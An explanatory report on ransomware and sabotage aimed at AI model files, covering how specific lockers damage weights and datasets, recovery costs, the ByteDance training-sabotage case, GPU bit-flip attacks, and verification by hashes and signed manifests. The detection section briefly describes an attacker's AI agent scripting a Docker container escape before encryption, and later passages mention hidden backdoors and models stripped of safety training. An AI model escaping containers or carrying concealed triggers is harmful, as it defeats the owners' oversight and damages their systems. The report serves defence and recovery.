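A loss of 0.0006% can still break a model, because some weights matter far more than others. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that setting a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, an early Meta model, destroyed the model's ability to write text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose about a thousandfold, and its scores on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered the scores by no more than a few percentage points.

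Yu and colleagues call these critical numbers super weights. They found no more than six in any model they examined, all in the early layers. If six super weights were at random positions in the 16 GB file, there would be about a 1 in 27,000 chance that VECT's unrecoverable regions included at least one.

VECT's regions depend only on the file's length, and super weights are at fixed places in a given model, so the same file would lose the same weights in every attack. Yu and colleagues published the positions of super weights for several common open models. An owner who had fine-tuned one of those models could check whether VECT had damaged a super weight and, if so, copy the value from the base model.

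The much more likely result is a model that loads and seems normal but has more than 32,000 slightly wrong weights. In SmolLM's file, the first array after the header holds the embeddings of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. VECT would destroy 598 weights there, covering the first token's embedding and a small part of the second's. Damage like this might show up only in text containing those tokens, so a few test questions would not be enough to approve the model for use.

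### How the file formats compare

The position of the structural information often matters more than the number of bytes a locker changes:

| Format | Where the structural information is | What partial loss means |
|---|---|---|
| safetensors | At the start | Nothing loads without the header, but the owner can often replace it. Other damage affects only the weights it covers. |
| PyTorch (.pt, .pth) | A zip directory at the end and a pickle near the start | Intact arrays are still readable as raw numbers, but the owner needs the pickle, or a copy of it from a similar model, to identify them. |
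| GGUF | At the start, with the tokenizer | The header can take up several megabytes, so a small encrypted region may leave most of it intact. Each lost byte affects more weights than in a 16-bit file. |
| Parquet | At the end | Losing the end makes the whole file unreadable by normal means. Other damage can cost one page of data or many. |
| FAISS | At the start and between blocks of data | Damage to a vector spoils one search entry. Damage to a recorded length can make the rest of the file unreadable. |

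The PyTorch row describes the zip-based format that PyTorch has used by default since 2020. Older files have a different layout.

Some lockers encrypt only the beginning of a file. *Technical Analysis of NailaoLocker Ransomware*, from the Japanese internet company IIJ, describes one that encrypts just the first 65,536 bytes of any file larger than that. In a safetensors file, this would normally destroy the header and thousands of weights. The same attack would miss the structural information in a Parquet file, which comes after the data according to Apache Parquet's *File Format*.

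VECT would normally leave a Parquet file's structural information unencrypted too, but the file would still not open. Parquet programs look for the length of that information in the last eight bytes of the file, and VECT adds its 12-byte nonce after them. An owner who did not know this could easily conclude that VECT had destroyed the whole dataset. Removing the 12 bytes would make the structural information readable again, but would not recover the encrypted data.

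A small amount of damage to a Parquet file can make much more of it unreadable. The format divides a table into groups of rows and stores each column of a group as a chunk made up of pages. Apache Parquet's *Error Recovery* explains that damage within a page loses only that page, while damage to a page's header loses all the remaining pages in the chunk. VECT's first region would include the first page header. If the dataset is a single column of text, 32 KB of damage could prevent a normal program from reading any of the first group of rows, which may be hundreds of megabytes. Smaller groups would limit the loss.

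A training dataset is usually still usable after losing some of its rows. The owner can drop the damaged groups and use the rest, as long as someone records which rows are missing so that people running later experiments do not assume the dataset is complete.

A vector index is seldom worth repairing, because rebuilding it from the documents is safer. If each embedding contains 1,024 32-bit numbers, a damaged 32 KB region covers only eight embeddings. But some kinds of FAISS index also store links from each entry to its neighbours, and damage to those links can make a search fail or miss passages without raising an error.

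### When recovery is hopeless

An owner can't recover a model from its encrypted files if the locker encrypted them completely and nobody has the key. Repairing the header doesn't help, because the weights are encrypted too. Partial encryption can be almost as bad if the weights were in an ordinary compressed archive. Many compression programs need the earlier part of a file to decode the later part, so a gap at the start can make the rest unreadable. There may also be nothing to recover if the intruder deleted the files after encrypting them and other data has since overwritten the space.

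A model can also be practically lost even when its weights are still readable. If its owner designed the architecture and the locker destroyed both the headers and the code, someone would have to work out the shape and order of hundreds of arrays from the numbers alone. If the locker completely encrypted the optimizer state, the owner may keep the model but lose the training run.

Before giving up or paying, the victim needs to know which locker ran. The file extension is a poor guide because ENCFORGE and NailaoLocker both add .locked. Coveware advises victims of Nitrogen's ESXi version to have the encrypted files analysed together with the malware that produced them. That malware can be hard to obtain, since ENCFORGE deletes itself after running, and so does VECT's Windows version by default. A disk image taken before anyone cleans or reinstalls the machine might preserve the deleted malware.

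Gangs often offer to decrypt a few files as proof that they have the key. VECT's ransom note promises this for up to four "small files". Files under 128 KB would decrypt correctly, because the fault affects only larger ones. A model's configuration file could therefore pass this test even if every weight file failed it, so the victim should ask the gang to decrypt a weight file.

Waiting for a key makes little sense with Sicarii or Nitrogen, so the encrypted files are worth keeping only if some parts are still readable. For ENCFORGE, a working private key probably exists. Police sometimes seize a gang's keys, and gangs occasionally release them when they close down. An ENCFORGE victim who can't recover the model now should therefore keep the encrypted files, the ransom note and any copy of the program.

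## What the loss of model files costs a developer

If nobody can decrypt or repair a developer's files, the developer has to redo any work that isn't saved in a surviving copy. This can mean months of training, labelling and testing, or no work at all if the same files are on a public website.

### Adding up the loss

A rough estimate needs only a few numbers:

**Loss = (days of work since the recovery point × cost of a day's work) + restoration + downtime**

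A developer who loses a day's work loses computing, staff time and data. Computing is the easiest to price, since rental companies publish hourly rates. Staff time includes choosing the data, planning experiments and comparing the results, as well as watching the training run. Data can cost more than either. If people labelled the lost examples by hand, the developer has to pay for the labelling again. Some data may no longer exist, such as records that customers have since asked the company to delete.

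The loss of experiment records is easy to overlook. Many of the training runs in a project fail or produce a worse model than another run, and the team can use their logs to avoid trying the same settings again. A team that still has its logs and code may therefore retrain a model much faster than it did the first time, while a team without them has to rely on memory.

Restoration means finding out how the intruder got in, rebuilding the machines, copying files back and testing the result. Downtime costs the developer lost income or extra expense while the model is unavailable. This cost may be close to zero for a research model that no customer uses.

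### Sysdig's estimate

Most accounts of ENCFORGE repeat Sysdig's cost estimate. Clark puts the cost of rebuilding a fine-tuned model for business use at $75,000 to $500,000, which he says covers cloud GPU rental for several training runs and the engineering hours needed to manage them. He does not give the model's size, the number of GPUs or the hours of work, so others can't check the estimate. His introduction also puts the cost at "upwards of $500,000", which makes the top of his range the minimum. The same post promotes Sysdig's security products, so the company has a reason to prefer a large number. Articles such as Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* repeat the estimate without adding evidence.

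GPU prices provide a partial check. The H100, an Nvidia processor widely used for training, had a median advertised price of $3.92 an hour in November, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). Customers often pay less than the advertised price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports actual transactions at $2.74 in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines market prices with a survey of contracts, gives $2.82.

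At $2.82 an hour each, eight H100s running non-stop for four weeks cost about $15,200. A company would have to run them for four and a half months to spend $75,000, and for about two and a half years to spend $500,000. Unless Clark has much larger clusters in mind, most of his estimate must be staff time. He says the hardware for a single run costs relatively little.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, which it priced at $294,000. That is within Sysdig's range, but V3 has 671 billion parameters, and few companies fine-tune anything nearly as large. The figure excludes salaries and the much greater cost of training V3.

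Sysdig's range is therefore believable for a model that several engineers worked on for months, but far too high for an adapter that one person trained in an afternoon. It may be too low for a victim who has also lost the training data, which Clark treats as a further problem because the company must reconstruct its dataset before retraining.

Clark also points out that the estimate is per model and that one run of ENCFORGE could encrypt every variant on a shared drive. But multiplying the estimate by the number of variants would usually overstate the loss, because variants tend to share data, code and much of the engineering.

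### Three developers compared

The developers below and their costs are invented, except for the GPU price. Each pays $1,000 a day for an engineer and $2.82 an hour for an H100.

A software company runs a customer-service chatbot on an unmodified copy of Llama 3.3 70B. After an attack, it can download the 141 GB of weights again in about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Two engineers spend a day rebuilding the server, and the company loses $5,000 of business in the meantime. To recover this way, the company needs a record of which version it was using, and the publisher must still have that version online.

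An insurance company of the same size has fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to sort claims. Two engineers spent 60 working days on the project, and their time cost $120,000. The training runs used eight H100s for six weeks in total, at a cost of $22,700. Staff labelled 20,000 old claims at five minutes each, which cost $66,700 at $40 an hour. The only copies of the weights, labels and logs were on one disk, so losing it means repeating the work. That takes 12 weeks, during which the company uses the original base model, whose extra mistakes cost $1,000 a day. Rebuilding the machines and testing the new model takes another 15 days of engineers' time.

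A frontier developer is training a model on 16,000 H100s, at a cost of about $1.08 million a day. It keeps copies of its checkpoints at several sites, and the newest copy the intruder could not reach is six hours old. The cluster then sits idle for three days while investigators confirm that the intruder is gone. Fifty engineers spend ten days each on the recovery.

| | Chatbot company | Insurance company | Frontier developer |
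|---|---|---|---|
| Work since the recovery point | None | 60 working days | 6 hours |
| Cost of redoing it | $0 | $209,000 | $271,000 |
| Restoration | $2,000 | $15,000 | $500,000 |
| Downtime | $5,000 | $84,000 | $3,249,000 |
| Total loss | $7,000 | $308,000 | $4,020,000 |
| Assumed yearly revenue | $3 million | $3 million | $5 billion |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 10% | 0.08% |

The frontier developer loses 13 times as much money as the insurance company, but the insurance company's loss is by far the largest relative to its means. This result does not depend on the downtime figure. If the base model were good enough to cause no extra mistakes, the insurance company would still lose more than 7% of a year's revenue.

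These losses depend on where the copies are kept. Destroying every copy of the frontier developer's checkpoints 60 days into training would cost it $65 million in computing alone. If the insurance company had kept a copy of its finished weights where the intruder could not reach it, its loss would have been close to the chatbot company's.

GPU prices matter much less to the insurance company than to the frontier developer. Paying the advertised $3.92 instead of $2.82 would add about $8,900 to the insurer's bill. Training a small adapter instead of the whole model would not have reduced the insurer's loss much, because computing makes up only 7% of it and the adapter would have needed the same labels.

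Finding the processors could be harder than paying for them. In early November, Sarı could confirm stock for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of listings for the newer B200. Some of the other listings may also have had stock, since many sellers don't publish their availability.

Small companies are also less likely to stop an attack before encryption or extortion. In the Sophos survey, 34% of victims with 100 to 250 employees did so, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000.

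### Why retraining produces a different model

After spending $308,000, the insurance company would have a new model trained for the same job, but with different weights from the one it lost.

Retraining may not reproduce the lost model exactly, partly because training is deliberately random. Training programs shuffle the examples, and the weights of a new adapter or a model trained from scratch start at partly random values. Engineers can make these choices repeatable by recording the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, but the ransomware may have encrypted that record too.

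Rounding adds differences that a seed cannot control. In the bfloat16 format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 again, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small calculations, and the order in which it combines them can change between runs. Training software can often force a fixed order, though this usually slows training, and a different type of GPU or a newer software version may still give different results. Small differences early in training affect every later step.

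The data will probably have changed as well. Web pages disappear, customers close their accounts, and a second group of labellers will judge some borderline claims differently from the first. Records of the training settings are often incomplete too. An engineer may have lowered the learning rate halfway through a run, or removed a bad batch of examples by hand, without writing it down.

The new model may match the old one's average score and still make different mistakes. If both sort 95% of claims correctly, they could still disagree on up to 10% of claims, provided they never get the same one wrong. A test report on the old model is therefore little help in predicting which claims the new one will get wrong, and the company has to repeat its accuracy, security and fairness tests. A customer or regulator that approved the old model may also need to approve its replacement. Approval can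 take longer than training, which prolongs the downtime.

Other parts of the system may depend on the exact weights too. If the company sends a claim to a human whenever the model's confidence falls below 80%, it would have to check that threshold again for the new model. If the lost model produced the embeddings for a vector index, the company would have to rebuild the whole index, because embeddings from two separately trained models are not comparable. Restoring an exact copy of the old file would avoid this work.

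### How much a decryption key is worth

An attacker who only encrypts files can charge for what a working key would save the victim. Suppose cleanup and lost business would still cost the insurance company $30,000 if it had the key, so the key would save it $278,000. If the company thinks the key has a 50% chance of working, paying more than $139,000 makes no financial sense, even before considering the legal risks and the further attacks the money would fund.

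By the same reasoning, the attacker has almost no leverage over the chatbot company, which can download its model in less time than a negotiation would take. The frontier developer also has little reason to pay, because it has to investigate and rebuild with or without the key, and the key would save it only six hours of training.

ENCFORGE's ransom note doesn't include a price. Most ransom payments are smaller than the "millions of dollars" that Clark warns a ransom can cost. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) puts the median payment among its clients at $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and the average at just over $1 million. The median had been $150,000 a quarter earlier, so neither figure is a good guide to what a particular gang will demand.

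Much of the difference between estimates of how many victims pay comes from who is counted. Coveware says that nearly 80% of incidents end without a payment, but it includes cases in which the attacker only stole data. Sophos found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted had paid. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks in its survey, so these victims account for about 27% of all attacks, which is much closer to the payment rate of just over 20% implied by Coveware's figure. The 27% leaves out anyone who paid without having had data encrypted. Coveware's clients have also hired a specialist, who may well talk some of them out of paying.

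Sophos also found that 66% of victims with encrypted data had used backups to recover it, up 12 percentage points in a year. Since 48% paid the ransom, at least 14% must have done both, perhaps because their backups were incomplete or because they wanted to prevent a leak. These percentages do not measure how much data the victims who paid got back. For a model, that depends heavily on the ransomware, since even a genuine decryption key would not undo VECT's damage to large files.

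Ransomware attacks have not declined even though fewer victims are paying. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that gangs listed 2,830 victims on their leak sites in the third quarter, the most on record. Part of that increase could come from more victims refusing to pay, since gangs mainly list those who refuse. At least one gang also posted a batch of cases that seem to be older.

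### How much silence is worth

An attacker who steals a model without encrypting it can sell the victim only a promise not to publish or resell it, and the victim cannot check that the attacker has deleted every copy. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) gives two examples of the risk. When police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026, after someone had reportedly paid to protect data stolen from the software company Klue, a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of it.

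Victims seem less willing to pay when attackers have only stolen data. Coveware estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that close to 25% of victims paid in one large theft campaign in 2021. Among its own clients, the share who paid in theft-only cases was 19% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*, and 15% in the second quarter of 2026, before rising slightly in the third. Coveware expects some gangs to return to simpler methods with more predictable results. If they return to encryption, developers with only one copy of a model would be attractive targets.

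The best-known extortion attempt involving AI models was a theft. In June 2026 a group called FulcrumSec demanded $25 million from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and said it had spent more than two months inside the company's networks. Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US$25m ransom* reports that the group claimed to have taken 33 trained models and 75 datasets from the company's Hugging Face accounts. The models and datasets made up 1.06 of the 1.3 terabytes it said it had stolen.

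Novo Nordisk (2026) confirmed much less in a statement on 11 June. It said that someone had gained access to a limited number of internal systems and copied non-public data, including personal data. The company also said that it had taken some systems offline but that its core operations were unaffected. The statement does not mention AI models. Reuters could not immediately verify the data that the group posted, according to its report in Claims Journal, *Hacking Group Claims Major Hack of Novo Nordisk And Attempted Extortion* (2026). A researcher who follows FulcrumSec told Reuters that the group's claims were "usually quite legit".

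FulcrumSec said Novo Nordisk negotiated for several weeks and then refused to pay, although the dates in the Reuters report suggest the talks lasted less than two weeks. The group published 264 GB of data, including three of the models as samples. Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem* describes a later release that allegedly contained 30 models and 70 datasets. The group said Chinese buyers had shown interest but that it had decided to give the files away. It had told Reuters that publishing stolen data was a better deterrent to companies that might refuse to pay.

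FulcrumSec may also have had trouble setting a price. It admitted that "99% of what these models are capable of is over our heads" and said it would need experts to work out the models' value to competitors. A gang that encrypts a model doesn't need to understand it, because the owner already knows what it would cost to replace.

Behnaz Karimi, who helped develop a framework for assessing ransomware defences, cited the Novo Nordisk case as an example of ransomware attacks on AI systems (Poireault, 2026, *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus*). But FulcrumSec claimed to have copied the models, not to have encrypted or deleted them. If so, Novo Nordisk had nothing to retrain. Its loss would come from competitors using the models, and the formula for lost work does not measure that loss.

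## Damage without encryption and how to verify weights

An intruder who alters a model's weights can leave every file in place, so the owner may not notice the damage for months. Meanwhile, each new backup includes the altered weights, and the older, clean backups expire. The owner then loses all the work done since the last clean backup and has to find out which decisions the faulty model influenced.

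Damage that goes unnoticed works poorly for extortion, because victims won't pay to undo an attack they don't know about. It is more useful for sabotage, and the best-known accusation of this kind involves an insider.

### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media accused an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, of sabotaging AI training with malicious code and causing losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had interfered with a training job but called the loss figure exaggerated, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. ByteDance had dismissed him in August.

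The company then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode (2024) reported. It accused him of tampering with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. It also said the interference had not affected official projects or other parts of the business.

ByteDance won only a small part of its claim. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the court ordered the intern, Tian Keyu, to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. The court rejected ByteDance's demands for 8 million yuan and an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum.

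Tian said in a podcast that month that he had used a program written by GPT to stop or stall another intern's jobs, about five times in ten days, because that intern had been shutting down other people's work. He accepts that he broke the rules but rejects the word "poisoning".

According to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), five former colleagues then published a much more serious account under their own names. They say the sabotage began in March 2024, three months earlier than ByteDance had alleged, and lasted until the end of July.

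In their account, the first target was LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. LlamaGen used a published language model to turn captions into numbers, and the colleagues say Tian mixed random noise into the team's shared data. Reports differ on whether the noise went into that model's weights or into outputs the team had calculated in advance and stored. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which describes stored outputs, adds that the code rescaled the noisy numbers to their original overall size, so routine monitoring showed nothing unusual. The project's leader spent weeks adjusting training settings and checking the storage. Training recovered only after he downloaded the original model again and locked its permissions.

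The colleagues say Tian then turned to Goku, a much larger video project, and altered the training software itself. Some changes made the model worse while the logs showed normal values. Engineers in three cities worked in shifts to find the fault. Checkpoints that had taken weeks to produce were often unusable. On 30 July an engineer found modified PyTorch code on one machine. According to the colleagues, its login records listed only its owners and Tian.

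Tian had not publicly answered these allegations by mid-October. iFeng checked the backgrounds of three of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on Goku, which suggests they were in a position to know but doesn't show that their account is accurate. No outside expert has published an examination of the code. Even in Tian's own version, an insider could disrupt a colleague's training without breaking into anything.

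If someone did alter the shared weights, comparing them with the public original could have saved the LlamaGen team weeks of work. Stored outputs are harder to check because no public copy exists, so the team would have needed its own record of the files' original contents.

### Errors induced in a GPU's memory

An attacker can also alter a model without touching its stored files. Computer memory holds bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and a Rowhammer attack reads one row so rapidly that it can flip bits in the rows beside it. Researchers had known about this attack for years in ordinary computer memory before *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on the NVIDIA A6000, a GDDR6 workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out.

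The researchers attacked five image-recognition models, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In the worst case, a single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%, the same as guessing at random among its 1,000 categories.

One bit can do this much damage because part of each 16-bit number is an exponent, which sets the number's size as a power of two. In the format the researchers attacked, changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, far larger than anything the model adds to it. The bfloat16 format, which most large language models use, has a longer exponent, so the same change would multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸.

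The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, so the main risk is to customers who share a card. NVIDIA recommends turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a flipped bit. On the A6000, this slows AI models by up to 10% and reduces the available memory by 6.25%, or 3 of the card's 48 GB.

ECC now looks much less reliable than it did in 2025. *GPUThor* (2026) reports flipping up to 23,500 times as many bits as earlier GPU attacks, and concludes that ECC is not a secure defence. ECC typically repairs one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detects two, so an attacker who can flip enough bits in the same block may get past it. ECC is still worth turning on because it also corrects ordinary hardware errors. A developer with a valuable model should also avoid sharing its GPUs with strangers.

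Reloading the model from an intact file removes the error. But if the model is still in training, the program may save the altered weight in the next checkpoint.

### Checkpoints that are already wrong

Faulty processors can corrupt checkpoints without any attacker. Engineers call this silent data corruption because the processor returns a wrong result and reports no error. *SCOUT* (2026) proposes detecting it by repeating selected calculations and comparing the results. The system keeps the newest checkpoint, a candidate awaiting tests, and a verified checkpoint that has passed them. After a confirmed silent error, training restarts from the verified checkpoint, which may be older but is less likely to contain the error.

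Published checkpoints can be wrong too. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied how Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, changed during training. The study's software computed a short fingerprint of each file's weights and stopped when two fingerprints matched. Files labelled as the standard model were exact copies of a separate version trained on deduplicated text. The paper doesn't suggest that anyone did this deliberately. The files loaded normally and had the right size, so a loading test or a size check would not have exposed the mistake.

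Detecting deliberate tampering during training is harder, because a saboteur may also control the logs. *SciCheck* (2026) takes its measurements from the gradient the optimizer applies, after any tampering. The developer also commits checkpoints to a ledger as training proceeds. A second scientist trains under the same plan and uses that run to judge the first. This might catch false readings like those Tian's former colleagues describe, but few companies would pay for a second run of a large model.

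*Training Witnesses* (2026) looks for unexplained changes between one training step and the next. It detected every structured corruption that meaningfully changed the model's output, but the test model had only 100 million parameters. Neither method is yet an established safeguard for models hundreds of times larger.

### Hashes, manifests and signatures

Checking a finished model is much easier, because its files should never change. The usual method starts with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, normally written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. File sizes and dates are much weaker evidence. Tian's former colleagues say his scripts restored the original dates of the files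 they altered.

A developer can protect a model in five steps:

1. Calculate a hash for each file as soon as the model has passed its tests.
2. Write a manifest, which is a list of every file's path and hash.
3. Sign the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.
4. Keep the private key away from the storage, on a separate signing service or in hardware that never releases it.
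5. Before loading the model, check the signature, hash every file again and refuse to continue if anything differs.

The list of hashes needs a signature because an intruder who can replace a weight file can usually replace a list stored beside it. The machine that loads the model should also get the public key from somewhere other than the model store. Otherwise the intruder could sign a false list and supply a matching key.

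Some tools verify models with a shared secret instead of a key pair. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) offers this option in a program that checks a model before loading it. A shared secret is simple, but every machine that can check a model can also forge an approval. With a key pair, an intruder on a serving machine finds only the public key, which can't be used to forge one.

The manifest has to cover the small files as well as the weights, because changing only the tokenizer could make a model misread its input. *BadEngram* (2026) demonstrates a similar problem in models that look up stored information in a separate memory table. Its attack leaves the table unchanged and alters the weights that combine the table's contents with the rest of the model, so checking the table alone finds nothing. In a test on a full-size model, a signed manifest covering every file exposed the tampering, and the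 verifier identified exactly the six weight arrays the attack had changed.

A good verifier also rejects a model with missing files, extra files or the wrong version. Without the version check, an intruder could replace a new model with an older one whose signature is still valid. The verifier should check the copy that the program will load. If a server hashes a file on a shared drive and reads it again a minute later, someone may have changed it in between.

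Manifests would also help a ransomware victim find which parts of a file to repair, if the developer had hashed each file in 64 MB blocks as well as in full. The 16 GB file in the earlier VECT example would have 250 blocks, and the locker would change only four of them, apart from the 12 bytes it adds at the end.

### How long hashing takes

Dhekne measured about 3.3 seconds to verify a 1 GiB file, or roughly 310 MiB a second. The table applies that speed to the files described earlier. The last column assumes 16 processes working at once, which requires storage that can deliver about 5.2 GB a second.

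| Files | One process | 16 processes |
|---|---|---|
| 140 GB of weights | 7 minutes | 27 seconds |
| 980 GB training checkpoint | 50 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 63 TB dataset | 54 hours | 3.4 hours |

Many processors have special instructions for SHA-256 and would be considerably faster, in which case the storage or network sets the limit.

Seven minutes of hashing matters little to a company that loads a model once a week, but more to a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises. Such a service could hash the files while copying them to each server, since it has to read every byte then anyway. A training program can divide the hashing among its processes, so 64 processes that each hash their own part of a 980 GB checkpoint would take about 47 seconds at Dhekne's speed.

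### The OpenSSF specification

Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer worked on a common signing method through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced the underlying format, which works with any type of model file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest much like the one above.

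Developers can sign models with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. This leaves no long-lived key for an intruder to steal. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, where a company can look for signatures it never authorised. This works only if someone checks the log, and a company with a secret project may not want its signatures to be public.

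NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. It has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer says Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, is adopting the format too. Publishers' signatures protect only the users who check them, and there is no good public count of how many do.

Maruseac recommends checking a model when someone uploads it, when a team deploys it and when it becomes an input to another model. The LlamaGen team was in the third situation. The project also plans to add signatures for datasets, which would cover stored outputs like LlamaGen's.

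### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature proves that a file has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the model was sound at the time. If a sabotaged training run or a silent processor error had already damaged a checkpoint, a developer could still sign it and the signature would be valid.

*BadEngram* lists further cases in which the check does not help: an intruder controls the signing system, controls the software that builds the model, or alters the weights in memory after the program has loaded them. GPUHammer's attack is an example of the last case.

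A valid signature doesn't fully protect a team that downloads models from strangers, because the signer may be dishonest. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested an audit that compares a suspect model with a trusted original to detect whether someone has removed its safety training. On model families it had not been calibrated on, the audit missed four of 57 stripped models and wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless ones. It fails completely if an attacker supplies a false original, so users still need to authenticate the original. The owner of a restored model doesn't need this audit, because comparing hashes is simpler and exact.

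### Testing a restored model

After restoring a model, its owner should also run a fixed set of evaluations and compare the results with those recorded before the attack. The questions, settings and expected answers need to be in the signed manifest, or an intruder could change them so that the damaged model passes.

If every hash matches, the weights are correct, and a short test is enough to catch a wrong software version or configuration on the rebuilt server. The test should run on the hardware that will serve the model, because CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) shows that identical weights can behave safely on one type of processor and dangerously on another.

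A repaired model needs far more testing. If its owner filled gaps with weights from a base model, the hash will not match and cannot show whether the repair is good enough. An average score can also miss a small loss, because the score of a model that is right 90% of the time will vary by about one percentage point by chance on a 1,000-question test. Comparing the model's answers with the original's one by one is more sensitive. Comparing the probabilities each model gives to every possible next word is better still, since these can shift before any answer changes.

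The number of questions limits what the test can find. If the damage affects one prompt in 1,000, a set of 500 random questions has a 39% chance of including an affected prompt, and the owner would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. To find damage confined to a few tokens, as in the earlier SmolLM example, the owner could run the model on a text that includes every token in its vocabulary.

None of this reliably finds a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Anyone who suspects deliberate alteration should restore a copy with a matching hash, even if the repaired model passes every test.

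A training checkpoint needs one more test, because a model can give good answers even when its optimizer state is damaged. The owner can resume training for a few hundred steps and compare the training loss with the original log. A sudden jump suggests that Adam's moments are damaged or that part of the checkpoint is missing. The manifest also needs a hash of the log, since the comparison is only as reliable as the log itself.

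## Detecting a locker at work

Catching a locker while it runs can save the files it hasn't reached, whereas comparing hashes can only show that someone has already changed a model. Catching one in the act is easier with finished weights, which should never change, than with training storage, where legitimate programs write and delete huge files all day.

### Changes to files

Only the accounts that release and delete models should change finished weights, so an alert can fire whenever any other account tries to write to, rename or delete a weight file. The same rule is useless in a checkpoint folder, where training jobs routinely write and delete files. A tool that measures the volume of changes would also have trouble distinguishing ransomware from a training job that saves 980 GB and then removes an older checkpoint.

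Detectors that look for bursts of changed files often react only after substantial loss, according to *DEFEAT* (2026). Models make this worse because they consist of so few files. If a detector's threshold is 100 changed files, a locker could encrypt three copies of the 30-file Llama model without setting off the alarm.

Clark recommends an alert for large numbers of new .locked files in folders that hold models. This alert takes little effort, but it works only if the locker renames files. Index Engines, which sells software for checking backups, ran 1,064 ransomware strains in its laboratory. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Ransomware shifts to data corruption, Index Engines says* that some left file names and timestamps unchanged.

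Defenders can also watch which programs open the weights. On a serving machine, only the serving process, the backup program and the hash checker have a legitimate reason to open them, so a newly downloaded program that does so stands out. This works less well on a research machine, because most experiments run under the Python interpreter, and so would a malicious script.

Antivirus products are a weak defence against a new locker. Clark found that common threat intelligence tools did not recognise ENCFORGE, and he published a rule that identifies it by text inside the program. The rule skips files under 2 MB, so a scanner has to unpack the compressed 1.5 MB copy that Sysdig downloaded before the rule can match it.

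*Rhea* (Kim, Hong and Mannan, 2026) points out that an intruder with root access can switch off any monitor on the same machine. The storage service is a better place for the monitor, because it receives every request to change a file and the intruder may have no control over it.

### Signs that come before encryption

In July, JADEPUFFER's agent wrote its first script for controlling Docker five minutes and 27 seconds before it wrote the version meant to start encrypting. An alert on the first Docker request would have given defenders those five minutes to respond. Since Langflow doesn't need Docker, any attempt to create a container should raise an alarm. According to Clark, a request for a privileged container that also has access to the host's disk or processes is a strong sign of an escape.

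GPU clusters run some privileged containers for legitimate reasons, such as installing drivers. The owner needs a list of these containers and the accounts that start them, or every maintenance job will set off the alarm.

Snapshot deletion is another early sign. Storage systems normally remove old snapshots on a schedule, so a deletion at another time or by another account deserves immediate attention. In an object store, the equivalent is a change that stops the system from keeping old versions or adds a deletion schedule, as Codefinger did.

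### Decoy files

A decoy is a file that no legitimate job should change. Kim and colleagues describe CanCal, a system that places decoys among valuable files and starts a more thorough check only when something modifies a decoy. This keeps monitoring overhead low.

For model storage, a decoy could be a small file with a .safetensors extension in its own folder. A locker that selects files by extension would eventually reach it, though perhaps only after encrypting the real weights. Using several decoys, with names that sort first and last, makes an early warning more likely.

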